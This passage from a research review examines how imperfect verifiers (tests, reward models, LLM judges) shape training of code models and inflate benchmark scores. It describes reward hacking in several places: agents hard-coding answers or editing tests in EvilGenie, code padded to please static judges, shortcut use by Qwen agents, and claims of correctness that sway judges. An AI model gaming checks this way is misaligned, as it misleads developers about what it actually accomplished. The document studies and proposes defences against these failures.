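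Adding the other rewards to the test-based one did not help consistently either. DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9 percent to between 8.4 and 10.8 percent in all five combinations. Dream-Coder's rose from 3.6 percent to between 8.7 and 11.1 percent in four of the five.

### Why a less accurate reward can train better

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the test-based reward to how rarely programs earned it. DiffuCoder's average test reward stayed near zero throughout training, so the reward, though more accurate, almost never distinguished one program from another.

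Suppose one program in 1,000 passes the tests and the reward is binary. Only about 1 percent of groups of ten then contain a passing program, so the other 99 percent give the model nothing to learn from. Pylint scores, however, differ within almost every group. If tidier programs are slightly more likely to be correct, or easier to turn into correct ones, rewarding higher scores moves the model slightly closer to writing correct programs with each group.

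Suppose an update based on Pylint scores is on average one-twentieth as useful as an update from a group with a passing program. If only one group in 100 has a passing program, the tests provide one useful update, while Pylint provides the equivalent of five. Once 10 percent of programs pass, about 65 of the 100 groups include both passes and failures, so the tests provide far more than Pylint. By then the model may also have learned to avoid Pylint's warnings, which would make the Pylint reward less useful.

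The advantage of the reward that reads the code is therefore temporary, and it depends on tidier programs being more likely to be correct. Otherwise, more frequent updates would only make the model's code tidier.

In this experiment, skipping the tests reduced the time per rollout only from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, because generating the programs took most of the time. Savings can be much larger for repository tasks with slow tests.

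### Models that score finished work

A judging model can be a general-purpose model that developers ask for a verdict, which is usually called a judge. It can also be a reward model, which they train specifically to give scores. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's developers trained a reward model on pass/fail results.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model with tests on SWE-bench Verified. A 32-billion-parameter agent attempted each issue 26 times, and a verifier chose one of the patches. The agent solved 34.4 percent of the issues in a single attempt, and for 64.4 percent of them, at least one of the 26 patches was correct.

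| How the patch was chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| By running tests | 43.7% |
| By a reward model | 42.8% |
| By both together | 51.0% |

Some of the tests already existed in the project, and another agent wrote the rest. Many patches passed the same number of tests, so the number passed could not rank them. On most issues, fewer than 20 percent of the new tests distinguished the best wrong patches from correct ones. A few of the new tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

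The reward model took as input the issue, the patch and the full record of the agent's work. It answered yes or no, and its probability of answering yes served as the score. This score can take any value from 0 to 1, so ties are rare. When the researchers trained a reward model with only the patch as input, the share of issues solved fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent.

Part of that drop is reasonable, because the record includes the results of programs the agent ran. But it also includes the agent's comments, which can be misleading. For one wrong patch to SymPy, the reward model gave the most attention to passages in which the agent said it had fixed the issue and handled unusual cases. If such a model supplied the reward in training, an agent could increase its reward by describing its work confidently.

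The combined method first uses the reward model to shortlist patches, then adds each patch's score to the number of new tests it passes. Since the score is never more than 1, it mainly affects the ranking of patches that pass the same number of tests. For example, a patch that passes eight tests and scores 0.7 gets a total of 8.7, which ranks it above a patch with eight passes and a score of 0.4 but below one with nine passes and a score of 0.1.

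### Choosing the best run and rewarding every run

Jain and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished patches, not to train the agent. A reward model that chooses well may still fail in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that improved results by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose the best run. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

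A reward model used to choose among several runs only has to give its highest score to a correct one, but in training, every score affects the model being trained. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

| Run | Scores from model A | Advantages | Scores from model B | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.27 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
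| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Both models choose a correct run, but training with model B makes the other correct run much less likely and one of the wrong runs slightly more likely.

Shum and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the invented example, the AUC is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B, which is no better than guessing. The AUCs of the two real reward models differed by 0.095.

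They also differed in calibration, which is how well the scores match the actual chance of success. About 90 percent of the runs that a well-calibrated reward model scores at 0.9 are correct. The reward model that trained successfully was about three times better calibrated. Because the two models differed in both respects, the experiment cannot show which difference caused the collapse. Some calibration errors are harmless under GRPO. If every score in a group is 0.2 too high, subtracting the group's mean removes the error.

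The final version, SWE-RM, was trained on agent runs labelled by whether the patch passed the task's fail-to-pass tests. It can therefore learn the tests' errors, including cases where an incomplete fix passes. An agent trained with SWE-RM in the reward scored 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained with tests alone.

A reward model may also become less reliable as the policy improves. One version had an AUC of 0.805 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash but 0.755 on runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, where its calibration was also worse. Perhaps a stronger model's mistakes are harder to recognize.

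### Comments that change a verdict

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether models judging code respond to details that do not affect what a program does. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each. After removing all comments, they added a misleading detail and asked six models whether the code was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

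| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Comment claiming the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Comment claiming an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 |
| Meaningless variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
| Unused extra function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 |
| Comment claiming a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
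| Comment describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |

The Youden index changes little, so it would not reveal the problem, which arises when training compares programs with and without the detail. If half the programs are correct, GPT-4o accepts 70.6 percent of programs that include a claim of correctness and 60.8 percent of programs that do not. The claim raises the average reward, so training would favour adding it.

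Like the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, the comment would probably do limited damage, because a model can add it and still write correct code. Even when every program has the comment, the judge can tell correct programs from wrong ones nearly as well as before.

Other judges reacted differently. An unused function made GPT-4o less likely to accept correct Python programs but made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded most strongly to the claim that the code was correct, which raised its acceptance of correct Python programs by 18.6 points and of wrong ones by 15.4. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the biases.

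These judges are much weaker than current models, so the percentages are out of date. Newer judges still make mistakes about code. Rajan found that a Claude model wrongly approved many of the new tests for lenient tasks.

Judges do better when the fault is visible in the text. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the tests. A judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. A reader can see a list of expected answers in a program, but has to work out what `largest` does with negative numbers to discover that it fails on them.

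Gating can limit the harm from a judge's errors, as it does with speed scores. Masud and colleagues give the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model's reasoning only if its program passes the tests.

### Judging web pages

Tests are poor at measuring some goals, such as whether a web page looks good and is easy to use. For these tasks, the Qwen Team first built a static judge, described in *The Verification Horizon*. It uses the source code and screenshots to score the page against a checklist of about 26 items, which cover appearance, layout and whether the page works.

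The judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did. It agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons between two models, although ties may account for some of the disagreement. Errors on individual pages can cancel out in an average over 671 tasks, but in training the model learns from scores for a few pages at a time. Good agreement on the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that the judge would work well as a reward.

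When the Qwen Team used static judges in reinforcement learning, the model learned to write longer and longer code for the style and behaviour of web pages. This raised the judges' scores without a matching improvement in the pages. Screenshots of a page at rest cannot show whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad entry, so the judges could reward code that appeared to handle these things but did not work.

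The team then built an interactive judge, which scores what happens when someone uses the page:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, then plans a series of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.
2. Software carries out the plan in a real browser and records the result.
3. A judging model scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

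Planning all the actions at once uses fewer resources than letting an agent decide on each step, and makes one bad step less likely to lead to others. Using the interactive judge as the training reward led to higher test scores than using the static judges, and code length remained stable.

The team also used the judge to select training examples. The model being trained wrote four versions of each page, the judge picked the best, and the model learned from the selected pages. This raised an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus's score on the team's human evaluation from 78 to 84.

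The interactive judge can still miss faults because it plans all its actions before the page responds to any of them. The plan may leave out the action that would expose a fault, just as a test suite may leave out the input that would expose one.

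## What a passing score shows after biased training

The argument that biased rewards make later scores unreliable runs as follows:

1. The rewards that train code generators err systematically.
2. Training makes programs that earn a reward more likely, including wrong ones.
3. Developers often grade the finished model with tests that have the same gaps as the reward.
4. The model's score therefore overstates how often its programs are correct, and by a different amount for each model.

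Audits have shown that the errors are systematic. Test suites for repository tasks repeatedly pass certain wrong patches and fail certain correct ones, partly because developers wrote the tests to validate one specific change, as OpenAI points out. How much these errors distort a score depends on the other steps.

### Two models with misleading scores

Suppose model A writes correct programs for 40 percent of tasks and model B for 38 percent. The tests pass 95 percent of each model's correct programs. They also pass 15 percent of A's wrong programs and 30 percent of B's, perhaps because B trained on tests with the same gaps. Their scores are

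A: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.470

B: 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.547

| Share of all programs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Pass the tests (the score) | 47.0% | 54.7% |
| Correct and pass | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| Wrong and pass | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| **Share of passes that are correct** | **81%** | **66%** |

B is slightly worse than A but scores 7.7 points higher. A much smaller difference in error rates would also reverse the ranking, because B scores higher than A whenever more than 17.6 percent of B's wrong programs pass.

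In general, if c is the share of a model's programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs that pass, and b the share of wrong programs that pass, then

share of passes that are correct = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

If the tests accepted 15 percent of both models' wrong programs, A would score 47.0 and B 45.4. The ranking would be right, but the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.6. The scores would still be misleading, and weak models would benefit most. With these error rates, a model correct on 10 percent of tasks would score 23 percent, while one correct on 90 percent would score 87 percent.

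Real models differ in how much they gain from faulty grading. Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT gained different amounts on HumanEval, as did Opus 4.6 and Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro.

### Sampling until a program passes

Developers often let a model try again until one of its programs passes the tests, then use that program. If each of A's programs has the same 40 percent chance of being correct, its first passing program is correct 81 percent of the time, however many attempts it took. Extra attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues described this limit on resampling in 2024.

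Real models solve some tasks much more often than others, which makes resampling even less useful. The table compares A with an uneven version of A that always solves 40 percent of tasks and never solves the rest. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Attempts allowed | A: some program passes | A: first pass is correct | Uneven A: some program passes | Uneven A: first pass is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
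| 1 | 47% | 38% | 47% | 38% |
| 5 | 96% | 77% | 73% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 88% | 40% |

The "some program passes" columns show pass@k. For the uneven model, pass@10 is 41 points higher than pass@1, but almost all of the increase comes from wrong programs that happen to pass. Fewer than half of the tasks that count as solved have a correct program.

If the error rates are the same on every task, no mix of easy and hard tasks can raise A above 81 percent. The limit is higher if the errors are concentrated in some tasks. If the tests for 15 in every 100 tasks accept every wrong program and the rest accept none, as in the earlier example, A can reach about 91 percent, because a pass on the other 85 tasks is fully reliable.

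Stricter tests also raise the limit, even if they reject many correct programs. Suppose the tests passed only half of A's correct programs but just 1 percent of its wrong ones. The Youden index would fall from 0.80 to 0.49, but 97 percent of passes would be correct. A would take longer, needing about five attempts per pass instead of two. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, that the accuracy a model can reach depends on how the verifier performs when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Small-scale measurements cannot predict that limit.

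### How training changes the error rate

The share of wrong programs that pass can change during training even if the tests stay the same. In the earlier example, 30 percent of a model's programs for a task are correct, 10 percent are false positives and 60 percent fail. So 70 percent are wrong, and 14 percent of those pass. If training raises both kinds of pass in the same proportion until only 30 percent of programs fail, 52.5 percent are correct and 17.5 percent are false positives. Then 37 percent of wrong programs pass, although 75 percent of passing programs are still correct.

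On new tasks, the error rate is unlikely to rise unless the model has learned a trick that works on many tasks.

Such a trick can reverse a ranking in practice, as happened with the Qwen Team's agents. The higher-scoring model, trained without a monitor, used a known shortcut in about 42 percent of its passes, compared with 1 percent for the other model. A copied fix can be correct, so the 42 percent measures how often the model may not have earned its pass, not how often its patch was wrong.

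### When a model writes its own tests

Tests from similar sources tend to have similar gaps. Many repository tasks use tests from pull requests, both for training and for grading. The connection is closest when the same model writes the programs and the tests, because it may overlook the same case in both.

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a method called CURE to train models to write both programs and unit tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The software runs every program on all 16 tests and on the trusted tests that come with the problem.

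A program earns a point for each trusted test it passes and counts as correct if it passes them all. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it instead loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

The goal is high reward precision, which is the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than a wrong program does:

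P(R₁ > R₂ | program 1 is correct and program 2 is wrong)

Here R is the number of generated tests that a program passes. Wang and colleagues proved that this probability approaches 1 as the number of tests grows, if and only if

μ = p(1 − g) − (1 − p)h > 0

where

- p is the share of generated tests that are correct,
- g is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test,
- h is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

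The proof assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Under that assumption, μ is the Youden index of a single generated test.

With CURE, wrong programs passed correct generated tests 36.5 percent of the time and incorrect tests 9.1 percent of the time. With a simpler reward, based only on whether a test accepted the correct programs, the figures were 42.2 and 14.7 percent, because that reward encouraged tests that were too easy and missed mistakes. If three quarters of the tests are correct, CURE's figures give μ = 0.75 × 0.635 − 0.25 × 0.091 = 0.45, so with enough tests a correct program would almost always rank above a wrong one.

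That conclusion depends on the tests' errors being independent. Suppose a model takes "largest" in the specification of `largest` to mean "furthest from zero". Its program returns −5 for [−5, −2], and its test for that list checks for −5, so the wrong program passes and a correct program, which returns −2, fails. If all the model's tests use such lists, μ is negative, and writing more of them makes the wrong ranking more certain.

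CURE does not reward programs for such misreadings, because the trusted tests determine a program's reward. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model using only tests written by their trained 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did when trained with trusted tests. Rewards from generated tests can therefore work well, at least when the test writer has learned from trusted tests and is not grading its own programs.

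In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to fix bugs in repositories and to write tests for those bugs. A test earned the reward if it failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. Many builders of training tasks use this same before-and-after check, which can reward incomplete tests. For one Django task, the model's test earned the reward although it checked only one of the two places that needed testing. Yang and colleagues warn that the rising reward for writing tests therefore overstated the model's improvement.

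The weakness matters when the model has to choose among its own patches. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests, and the software selected the patch that did best on those tests. The selected patch passed the official tests on 60.4 percent of issues, up from 48.0 percent with one patch and one test. Selecting with the official tests instead solved 73.8 percent of issues with only 30 patches each. On roughly 13 percent of issues, then, the model had written a patch that passes the official tests, but selecting with its own tests picked one that fails them.

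### Scores on tasks with lenient tests

If lenient tests raise scores, models should do better on the tasks that have them. Rajan checked this with the results of 134 public submissions on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the attack experiments. On 28 of those tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The pass rate on these 28 tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult, and 130 of the 134 submissions did better on the 28 tasks in this comparison.

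Lenient tests alone are unlikely to produce such a large gap. To add 28.6 points to the score of a model like A, which gets 60 percent of tasks wrong, the tests would have to accept nearly half of its wrong programs.

A better explanation is that Sonnet 5.5 could expose gaps only on the 32 tasks it could pass, and those tasks are easier for other models too. Models passed them 27.1 points more often than the rest, which is close to the original gap. Rajan also drew random sets of tasks with the same difficulty ratings and the same number of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass. In 9 percent of these sets, the gap was at least as large as the original, so the original gap could easily be due to chance.

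Combining three runs of the attacker gave somewhat stronger evidence. For the 29 tasks it exposed in at least two runs, the gap was 30.9 points, and only 1.4 percent of comparable random sets had a gap at least that large. Lenient tests therefore probably raise scores, but this comparison cannot show by how much, because the attacker exposed 35 of the 39 tasks it could pass, leaving only four for comparison. The number of submissions adds less evidence than it seems to, because all 134 models attempted the same 49 tasks.

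### Wrong patches on leaderboards

A more direct approach is to examine the patches that passed. Rajan collected 1,344 of them for DeepSWE 1.1, from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches, and compared each with the reference solution.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the official tests | 1,344 | 100% |
| Differed from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
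| Also judged wrong by two models | 47 | 3.5% |
| Also confirmed as wrong in a stricter model review | 12 | 0.9% |

The stricter review confirmed 12 patches as wrong, judged 20 harmless and could not decide about 15. The 12 wrong patches came from four of the five models. Rajan wrote tests that catch all 12 and ran them on the 437 passing patches that every leaderboard model had produced for the same eight tasks. The tests rejected another 19 patches, which Rajan has not reviewed.

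A smaller check of Terminal-Bench 2 found 4 wrong results among 142 passes, mostly on tasks that Rajan had picked because their tests cover few of the requirements. In one case, a program for drawing random numbers gives wrong results for skewed distributions, but the tests use only a symmetrical one.

Yao and colleagues report a far higher error rate with TestJack, their automated audit. They examined 4,487 passing runs by several Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models and judged 1,545 (34.4 percent) wrong. Counting those runs as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

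TestJack uses two agents to apply the rule described earlier for proving a patch wrong. One writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate, and the other checks whether the instructions require the behaviour being tested.

The audit covered five benchmarks, including 13 tasks from SkillsBench (a varied collection of agent tasks) and two from SWE-Marathon (very long software projects). The last column below is calculated from the published counts, assuming that every run that failed the official tests was wrong.

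| Benchmark | Runs that passed | Passing runs judged wrong | Wrong runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 45.7% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passes that are wrong varies sevenfold across the five benchmarks. If TestJack's verdicts are right, about a quarter of wrong runs pass the tests on each benchmark, so passes are less reliable on the harder benchmarks mainly because agents get more tasks wrong there. The true shares may be higher than those in the last column, especially for SWE-bench Pro, where strict tests rejected some correct patches.

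Some of the patches that TestJack rejected are clearly wrong. One task is to make the music server Navidrome store the image files for each album in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch never creates the database column that should hold them. The patch passes because the benchmark runs a single test, which checks only that scanning a folder finds cover.jpg. It fails the project's existing database tests, but the benchmark does not run them.

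Another task is to count the notes that a program could not move because of a conflict. The patch reports one failure no matter how many there are, and the official test contains exactly one conflict.

### Why the estimates differ

For DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues judged 43.5 percent of passes wrong, and Rajan judged 0.9 percent wrong. The two audits may disagree more about what counts as an error than about how the patches behave. In Rajan's sample, 40.3 percent of patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's 43.5 percent. TestJack counts a patch as wrong if it fails one test that the reviewing agent considers valid. Rajan required two models and a stricter review to agree, and did not count unclear cases.

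The samples differ as well. Rajan studied a later version of the benchmark, limited the audit to five leading models, and left out tasks that had already been repaired or excluded. TestJack also searches more thoroughly for errors, with up to three rounds of tests for each patch.

A comparison in TestJack shows how much the result depends on the method. Yao and colleagues also tried a partial audit, which examines a few patches per task closely and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On the three benchmarks where they used both methods, the full audit marked 1,265 of 2,931 passes wrong and the partial audit marked 1,863, but only about 916 passes were marked wrong by both. Those 916 are 31 percent of all passes, while 75 percent were marked wrong by at least one audit.

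Yao and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to vague instructions. One DeepSWE task requires a flag that shows whether a log window is following the newest entries. The instructions do not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false, while all 30 passing patches set it to true.

In such cases, they excuse a patch if the instructions never state the requirement and more than half of the models ignore it. They acknowledge that this may excuse too much. Models may understand an unstated requirement and still ignore it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that no test checks. The audit could then miss some of the effects of biased training.

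Models made the final judgement in both studies. Rajan's count of 12 patches is a cautious minimum. TestJack's two versions disagree, which is a reason to doubt its exact percentages. The true error rate for DeepSWE probably lies between the two estimates.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

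METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68 percent, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The half of the passing patches that maintainers rejected are not necessarily all wrong, because maintainers could also reject a patch for being wordy or for ignoring the project's conventions. They turned down about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, so a rejection is weak evidence of a bug. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after a review.

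The reasons for rejection are more informative than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly resolve the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on which model wrote the patch. These models are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

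METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 issues involved, which suggests that strict tests were a minor problem in these three projects.

### Accuracy can survive a lenient reward

In Zhang's MBPP experiment, a lenient reward barely affected accuracy on new tasks. If that result holds more widely, developers can train on imperfect tests and still get capable models.

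However, Zhang could establish this only by scoring both models with a larger set of tests. Comparing their training rewards would have made the model with the lenient reward look more than 8 points better. The experiment is good evidence that ability can survive biased training, and it also shows that a score from the biased tests can misrepresent that ability.

Testing a model on new tasks does not remove the problem, because held-out tests can have the same gaps as the training tests if developers built both in the same way. A model that learned to exploit those gaps in training also gets a higher held-out score, as the Qwen Team's agents did by using shortcuts.

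The objection does weaken one part of the argument, because a developer cannot infer from a lenient reward alone that a model's ability has suffered or that its score is badly inflated, especially on short exercises with no general trick to learn.

### Making a score informative

A second set of tests helps if its errors are independent of the first set's. Suppose A's programs must pass two suites, each of which accepts 95 percent of correct programs and 15 percent of wrong ones. If the errors are independent, 36.1 percent of A's programs are correct and pass both suites, and 1.35 percent are wrong and pass both. The share of passing programs that are correct rises from 81 to 96 percent. If the second suite makes exactly the same errors as the first, the share stays at 81 percent.

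Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that combines held-out tests with a scoring guide written by project maintainers. The guide covers whether a patch behaves correctly, breaks existing features, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

Tests that developers write in advance miss many of the mistakes models make. Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a test suite before anyone has seen a model's patch. SWE-ABS caught 9.9 percent of the patches that the full TestJack audit judged wrong, while the cheaper version of TestJack, which examines some of the patches first, caught 72.4 percent. The full audit agreed with only about half of each method's rejections, so someone would still need to review them.

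A more direct way to correct a score is to review a random sample of the model's own programs, both passing and failing. For B, reviewers would find that about 66 of every 100 passing programs are correct, as are about 4 of every 100 failing ones. The estimate of B's true success rate is then

0.547 × 0.66 + 0.453 × 0.04 = 0.38

With 100 programs of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points. That is small enough to show that B's score of 54.7 is far too high, but not to tell whether B is better or worse than A.

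Error rates from another model are a poor substitute for the model's own. Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (0.547 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.50, which is still 12 points too high. Error rates can also change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model producing the answers became stronger. That verifier worked without reference answers, so the error rates of test suites may be more stable.

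In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for this kind of training. It asks researchers to publish:

- the verifier's identity, version and settings, and separately the grader behind the final score
- the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, or its Youden index with a margin of error, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training
- the reward from a trusted check alongside the training reward
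- results for the best and final versions of the model, with pass@1 next to pass@k and the variation between runs
- results for more than one model family, and for random rewards and rewards that depend only on format
- results for each problem on benchmarks newer than the model, with a check for memorized answers

The Youden index alone would not show how many passes are correct. Tests that accept 95 percent of correct programs and 15 percent of wrong ones have an index of 0.80, and so do tests that accept 80 percent of correct programs and no wrong ones. In A's case, 81 percent of passes would be correct with the more lenient tests and 100 percent with the stricter ones. Researchers therefore need to report both error rates. The protocol calls for these rates only for the verifier that supplies the training reward, but readers also need them for the tests used for the final score.
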